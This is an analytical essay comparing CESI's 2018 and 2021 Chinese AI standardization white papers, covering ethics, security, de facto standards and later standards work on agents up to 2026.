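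Besides murder and robbery, the uses in Intellifusion's diagram include managing the "floating population" (a Chinese term for migrants living away from their registered home), telling residents from strangers, and issuing warnings about unusual comings and goings. These uses affect people nobody suspects of a crime. The risk assessment model has indicators that cover this situation, including privacy and the right to know, but CESI does not apply them here.

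CESI gives accuracy figures for four of the other cases, but not for the police system that recognises people. It reports 99 percent for a system that recognises wild elephants in Yunnan, 85 percent for one that reconstructs vehicle routes on toll roads, and 90 percent for Huawei's tool for diagnosing lung disease. For SenseTime's pathology software, it reports that the system detected 100 percent of high-risk cases and correctly ruled out more than 80 percent of negative samples. These figures are hard to judge because CESI does not give the size of the test samples or the test conditions.

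Data security comes up occasionally, for example when Huawei processes scans on the hospital's premises. But none of the nine cases discusses privacy or names a standard from CESI's inventory. The companies evidently wrote to advertise their products, and CESI points out that it had little space for each case. Still, CESI chose the cases and could have asked every company for an error rate and a sentence on personal data.

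### The separate white paper on AI security

The best defence of CESI is that security already had its own white paper, which CESI may have seen little reason to repeat. TC260 dated that paper October 2019, and CESI posted it on its website on 1 November, though SESEC puts the official release at a TC260 meeting on 27 December. CESI knew the work well, since it heads the list of 29 institutions that wrote it, and several names, such as Cheng Haixu and Wang Xiaopu, appear among the contributors to both papers.

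TC260 covers the risks in much more detail than CESI does and describes four kinds of attack on AI systems. Attackers can use adversarial examples, poison the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, copy a model by sending it many queries and training another on the answers, or target the software and hardware on which the model runs. TC260 notes that Chinese security companies had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in frameworks such as TensorFlow and Caffe. CESI was also concerned about this kind of software, but for commercial reasons, because it came from abroad.

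Other risks can arise without an attacker. Training data can bias decisions about credit, jobs or crime, and developers often cannot explain how a deep learning model reached a result. TC260 also discusses failures in handling data, citing the Chinese company SenseNets, which exposed face recognition data on more than 2.5 million people in February 2019 because it had left a database without a password. The paper then covers misuse, such as voice imitation for fraud, and wider effects on employment, personal safety and national security, including weapons that choose their own targets.

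TC260 derives eight attributes of a secure AI system from this analysis. Confidentiality, integrity and availability come from ordinary information security. TC260 defines each of the other five, which are controllability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy. Robustness, for instance, is the ability to maintain performance under interference or harsh conditions. All the attributes except integrity and availability appear by name among the indicators of CESI's risk assessment model, which was at an early stage two years later.

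TC260 also proposes a framework of security standards in six parts, with almost the same headings as the six kinds of security standard in the 2020 Guidelines. The examples also match, including smart door locks and customer service. This portion of part H of the Guidelines very probably comes from TC260's paper. Chinese standards officials had therefore thought about AI security in some detail before CESI wrote its second edition, even though that edition treats the subject only briefly.

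This defence has limits. CESI's description of TC260's work covers only biometrics and omits the 2019 paper, so readers of the second edition would not learn from it that a fuller treatment existed. More importantly, TC260's paper was also a plan. In 2019, TC260 acknowledged that China had no official security standards for AI itself, and almost two years later CESI's inventory still listed none as issued. The defence is even weaker for ethics. TC260 surveys ethical principles from several countries and counts fairness as part of security, but its framework has no category for ethics. The risk assessment model was therefore the only ethics project in either scheme.

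TC260 returned to the subject with an AI security governance framework, which SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025) dates to September 2024. A draft system of AI security standards followed in January 2025. According to SESEC, the draft divides the risks within AI systems into model and algorithm risks, data risks, and system risks, the same three categories CESI used for technology risk in 2021.

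## How its priorities differ from the 2018 edition, and what followed

The 2018 edition had a separate section on safety, ethics and privacy, and devoted one of its five recommendations to them. The 2021 edition has neither. CESI also changed which standards it considered urgent, and paid more attention to international posts and to standards that succeed in the market.

### The section on safety, ethics and privacy

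Ding (2018), in *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'*, translated the missing section, which starts from autonomy. Once started, an AI system makes decisions without further instructions, and these can have consequences that even its designers did not foresee. CESI contrasted AI products, which anyone with the right skills can build cheaply, with nuclear technology, which needs large infrastructure. The authorities can neither follow an AI product's operation nor easily control its spread. Since existing controls would not work, regulators would have to make sure that the technology itself met ethical requirements.

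CESI also wrote that a system's initial settings influence the goals it pursues, so its design goals should agree with the interests and morals of most people. The system could then make relatively safe decisions even if circumstances changed. This is close to what AI safety researchers call alignment, although CESI did not use the term.

Under the principle of human interest, AI should ultimately benefit people. CESI's example of a violation is a university that trains an admissions system on past decisions biased against women, so that the system repeats the bias and may make it worse. Under the principle of liability, developers should be responsible for the technology, and there should be a system to compensate for harm from its use. Liability requires transparency about how an AI system reaches its decisions. Companies should record necessary data and accept reviews of their algorithms,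 but may keep core parameters secret. CESI complained that engineers tended to ignore ethics.

CESI argued that consent was no longer enough to protect privacy, because AI can infer private facts that people never agreed to disclose, either from public data or from their friends' data. It added that improper use of personal data by government departments and their staff deserved "sufficient attention", a fairly bold statement for an institute under a ministry. Three years later, CESI presented a police system that builds files on people, and did not mention privacy.

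The first edition also lists eight needs that standards should meet. The seventh concerns systems that directly affect human life and may threaten people. CESI wanted standards bodies to regulate and assess such systems before they came into wide use.

On ethics, the 2021 edition contains only two sentences and a statement that standards can reduce privacy problems and help ethics keep up with technology. Its list of problems follows the order of the production chain, with ethics last. The first edition's review of the industry had no such list, though CESI admitted elsewhere in that edition that China lagged in algorithms and high-end chips.

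The second edition is also much shorter. In English versions by the same translators, its main text ends on page 29, while the first edition's recommendations begin on page 54. CESI dropped a history of AI and a long introduction to its technologies, and cut the industry review from about eight pages to five. The review therefore takes up roughly the same share of the text as before, but coverage of safety, ethics and privacy shrank from three pages to a few sentences.

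### Six parts become eight

The eight-part scheme has two more parts than the first edition's because it splits some of the old ones. The table compares the number of entries in each inventory.

| Part in 2018 | Entries | Parts in 2021 | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 12 | A Foundations | 14 |
| Platforms and support | 33 | B Supporting technology, C Basic software and hardware | 9 |
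| Key technologies | 67 | D General technologies, E Field technologies | 71 |
| Products and services | 23 | F Products and services | 30 |
| Applications | 55 | G Industry applications | 58 |
| Security and ethics | 10 | H Security and ethics | 33 |
| Total | 200 | | 215 |

The "platforms and support" category shrank while the government gave hardware and software a separate part. In 2018, 27 of the category's 33 entries concerned big data, cloud computing or sensor networks. CESI left nearly all of this work out of the 2021 inventory, and the remaining entries show that there was little work on AI chips and frameworks.

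The number of standards listed under security and ethics more than tripled, even though the 2021 edition dropped the ethics section. Most of the growth came from ordinary information security, and some came from reclassification. For example, a smartphone security standard (GB/T 32927-2016) moved into this category from products. The 2021 inventory does include one ethics standard, the risk assessment model, whereas the 2018 inventory had none.

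The diagram of the first scheme lists seven industries, and that of the second lists 16. CESI had already discussed some of the added industries in 2018, including agriculture, environmental protection and the courts. The second scheme dropped one subcategory, data, which the first had placed among the foundations.

### Which standards were urgent

CESI listed 31 urgent standards in 2018, although Ding and colleagues counted 23. The list contains every standard marked "to be developed" in the inventory, so it was less selective than it looks. Eight of the 31 concerned speech interaction, including a guide for evaluating smart speakers. Another seven concerned computer vision and virtual or augmented reality, and six platforms, edge computing and chips. The only security standard was for "situational awareness", or monitoring for threats.

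The 2021 edition lists ten priorities, down from 31 in the 2018 edition, and none is specifically about speech or vision. Two of the ten, on risk assessment and privacy-protecting machine learning, fall under security and ethics, a larger share than in 2018, when only one did.

Progress on the first list was slow. By mid-2021, only one of its 31 items, the general specification for speech interaction systems (GB/T 36464.1-2020), had become a national standard under the same title. Work had started on others. The AI vocabulary was under study, and there were group standards for testing chips. The security standard and the reference architecture were no longer in the inventory.

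### The recommendations

| Subject | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Overall design of AI standards | Better working mechanism, led by the national AI subcommittee and the General Working Group |
| Core technology | Breakthroughs in algorithms, data and hardware | No separate recommendation |
| Key standards | Terminology, frameworks, algorithms, platforms | Benchmarks, hardware interfaces, framework compatibility, selected applications |
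| Testing and use | Public platform for conformity tests | Promotion, pilot zones, conformity assessment, public platform |
| Safety, ethics and privacy | Better standards, laws and policies | None |
| De facto standards | None | A method for creating Chinese ones |
| International work | Part of the recommendation on key standards | A separate recommendation |

CESI introduced the 2018 recommendations as priorities for *robot* standardization, probably because the word was left over from another document, so individual phrases in them do not deserve too much weight. The change in subjects between the two editions is stronger evidence that priorities shifted.

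#### De facto standards as a trump card

A de facto standard is a specification that becomes standard through wide use rather than a formal decision. TensorFlow and PyTorch became standards this way, and a chip maker that supports neither will struggle to find users. CESI calls de facto standards the "assassin's mace" of industrial competition. The English sounds more warlike than the original term, *shashoujian* (杀手锏), which in everyday Chinese means something like a trump card.

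CESI wanted to learn from CMMI, an American model for grading how well organizations develop software, and from DCMM and ITSS, Chinese schemes for data management and IT services respectively. Such schemes can spread because customers ask their suppliers for a certificate. CESI therefore proposed training, testing and product certification, combined with open-source communities and large infrastructure projects.

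This method seems better suited to grading companies than to displacing a foreign framework. Developers choose a framework because it works well and others use it, and a certificate changes neither. The open-source part of the proposal is more relevant, but CESI gives no details.

There is also some tension with the 2018 edition, in which CESI complained that large companies used open-source algorithms and ties between platforms to lock in users. CESI wanted common standards to prevent monopolies, but a successful Chinese de facto standard could create the same lock-in. Ding and colleagues had warned that China's assertive approach to standards might lock in users and stifle competition.

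#### More Chinese secretaries and conveners

The fifth recommendation of the 2021 edition is mostly about taking part in international standards work. CESI wanted China to help its experts become conveners, who lead working groups, and secretaries, who organize the work and its documents. It also wanted China to coordinate Chinese proposals and host more international meetings. The purpose was to strengthen China's "right to speak" (*huayuquan*, 话语权), meaning its influence over what others discuss and decide.

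CESI (2018) already had this ambition, writing in the preface to the first edition that China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line" and that China could seize the "commanding heights" of standards innovation. It wanted China to use its influence to promote universal principles and standards for AI safety, because national rules differed and no common agreement existed. In 2021 CESI still sought influence but no longer tied it to safety.

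Ding and colleagues saw the first edition and the Beijing meeting of the international AI subcommittee as part of an effort to shape global rules, including rules on ethics and social issues. They thought Chinese success might favour government-driven technical organizations over independent civil society. The second edition gives little support to the idea of a Chinese campaign on ethics, since CESI treats the subject mainly as work done abroad, but it supports their point about the "right to speak" much better.

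Two of their other points are less accurate. They expected Chinese contributions mainly in products and applications, but Chinese delegates in Beijing proposed work on representing and compressing neural networks, and most of CESI's priorities in 2021 were in the same lower layers. They also reported that ISO and IEC were adopting 20 of the 200 standards in CESI's inventory, but the Chinese table shows that those 20 standards adopt international ones, 19 in biometrics and one in robotics.

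### Why the ethics section disappeared

CESI does not explain the change, so the evidence for its reasons is circumstantial. One possibility is a division of labour with TC260, whose 2019 white paper already covered AI security. CESI has continued to work on the subject there, and again headed the list of drafters when TC260 issued a draft guide to the security of AI applications in January 2026. A division of labour would explain the treatment of security better than that of ethics, which TC260's scheme left out. It also would not explain why CESI wrote about safety in 2018, when TC260 was already responsible for information security.

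The white paper's purpose had also changed. CESI described the first edition as an "initial link" between technology, industry and standardization and used it to call for wider cooperation. By 2021 the Standardization Administration of China and its partners had issued the 2020 Guidelines, and CESI's task was to carry them out. A working document needs less general discussion, which would also explain why the 2021 edition dropped the history and the introduction to AI technology. But the Guidelines also called for ethics standards, so carrying them out should have given CESI more to write about ethics than it had in 2018.

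The third explanation is that CESI gave ethics a lower priority. The best evidence is the absence of ethics from the recommendations, where CESI would naturally have put it if it considered the subject urgent. But the number of ethics standards grew from none to one, and that standard is among the ten priorities. Authorship may also have mattered, since all five Beijing universities among the original contributors had left, but CESI does not record who wrote the ethics section.

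The new purpose probably explains most of the missing text. It does not explain the missing recommendation, so ethics does seem to have become a lower priority for CESI, even as technical work on risk and privacy began.

Later material suggests a similar change in priorities, though it mostly concerns international trends. In slides that SESEC (2025) published, CESI described a shift in standardization from trustworthiness to the quality of products and services. It also noted that the tone of the 2025 Paris AI summit had moved from safety to innovation and development.

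### The 2024 guidelines

MIIT issued the next version of the scheme, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Standardization Administration. The Guidelines are dated 5 June and went online on 2 July. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had co-issued the 2020 Guidelines, was not an issuer this time.

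The new scheme has seven parts and in some ways returns to the first edition's structure. It again combines supporting technology with basic software and hardware in one part, and general with field technologies in another. Data is again a separate subcategory. The main addition is a part for manufacturing, which covers the process from product design to marketing and emphasizes raw materials, consumer goods and equipment.

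MIIT and its partners also removed the separate headings for ten of the 19 subcategories that had no entry in 2021, including quantum computing, brain-inspired computing, public security, courts and gaming. They kept the approach of CESI's priority list. Cooperation between software and hardware became a subcategory, with standards for adapting chips to frameworks, and the virtualization of computing equipment is also included.

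The additions reflect how much AI had changed since 2021:

- Large models have their own subcategory, with standards for training, deployment and the evaluation of what they generate. The description of the industry also has a new "model layer".
- Intelligent agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, have one for functions such as breaking down tasks and working with other agents.
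- Embodied AI, or AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot, has another.
- Other new subcategories cover computing centres, digital humans and sustainability, including energy use and carbon emissions.

The 2021 edition renames "security and ethics" to "safety and governance" and makes the content more specific. The governance standards are to cover robustness, traceability, fairness, explainability, ethical risk assessment and ethical review throughout a system's life cycle. Safety and security standards now include labels that identify AI-generated content. Several concerns from the 2018 edition thus reappear as technical requirements, but its warning about government use of personal data does not.

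Unlike CESI in 2021, the ministries set numerical targets. By 2026, they wanted more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying them, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. The last target is modest, since participation can mean much less than leading a project or holding a post.

### Agents and mandatory standards in 2025 and 2026

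By August 2026 China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to an MIIT official quoted in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). This total covers all years, so it does not show whether the ministries reached their target of 50 new ones. An official also said at the same press conference that several cities were organizing ethics reviews of AI.

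Much of the newest work concerns agents. In 2026 the authorities issued eight national documents on how agents connect with one another, GB/Z 185-2026 (马, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*). They cover how an agent proves its identity, describes its abilities, finds other agents and calls on tools. CESI led the drafting, which involved more than 30 organizations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. The prefix GB/Z marks a guidance document, which is weaker than a recommended standard.

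The process resembles CESI's plan for de facto standards. CESI and more than 80 partners launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2025, and companies began pilot use that December, before the official documents came out. It is unclear whether developers outside China will adopt the protocols, and unless they do, a Chinese protocol can hardly become a global de facto standard.

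In 2018 CESI wanted standards for grading how intelligent an AI system is, but admitted that this was difficult and disputed. On 30 April 2026 the market regulator approved a framework for grading AI devices, according to 国家市场监督管理总局's *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026). The framework is limited to devices, and it too is only guidance.

China has continued to use international meetings as CESI recommended. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, participants in a standardization forum began drafting global guidelines for AI-driven industrial robots and machines, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). A document from such a forum lacks the standing of an ISO or IEC standard, but the forum's organizers can move faster and have more say over the agenda.

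The biggest change is in legal force. None of the 215 entries in the 2021 inventory was a mandatory national standard. In 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic safety requirements for AI agent applications (国家标准委, *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026). A binding standard on agents would be closer than anything in the 2021 edition to CESI's 2018 request that dangerous systems be assessed before wide use. The committees still have to draft the text, collect comments and review it, while companies are already deploying agents.
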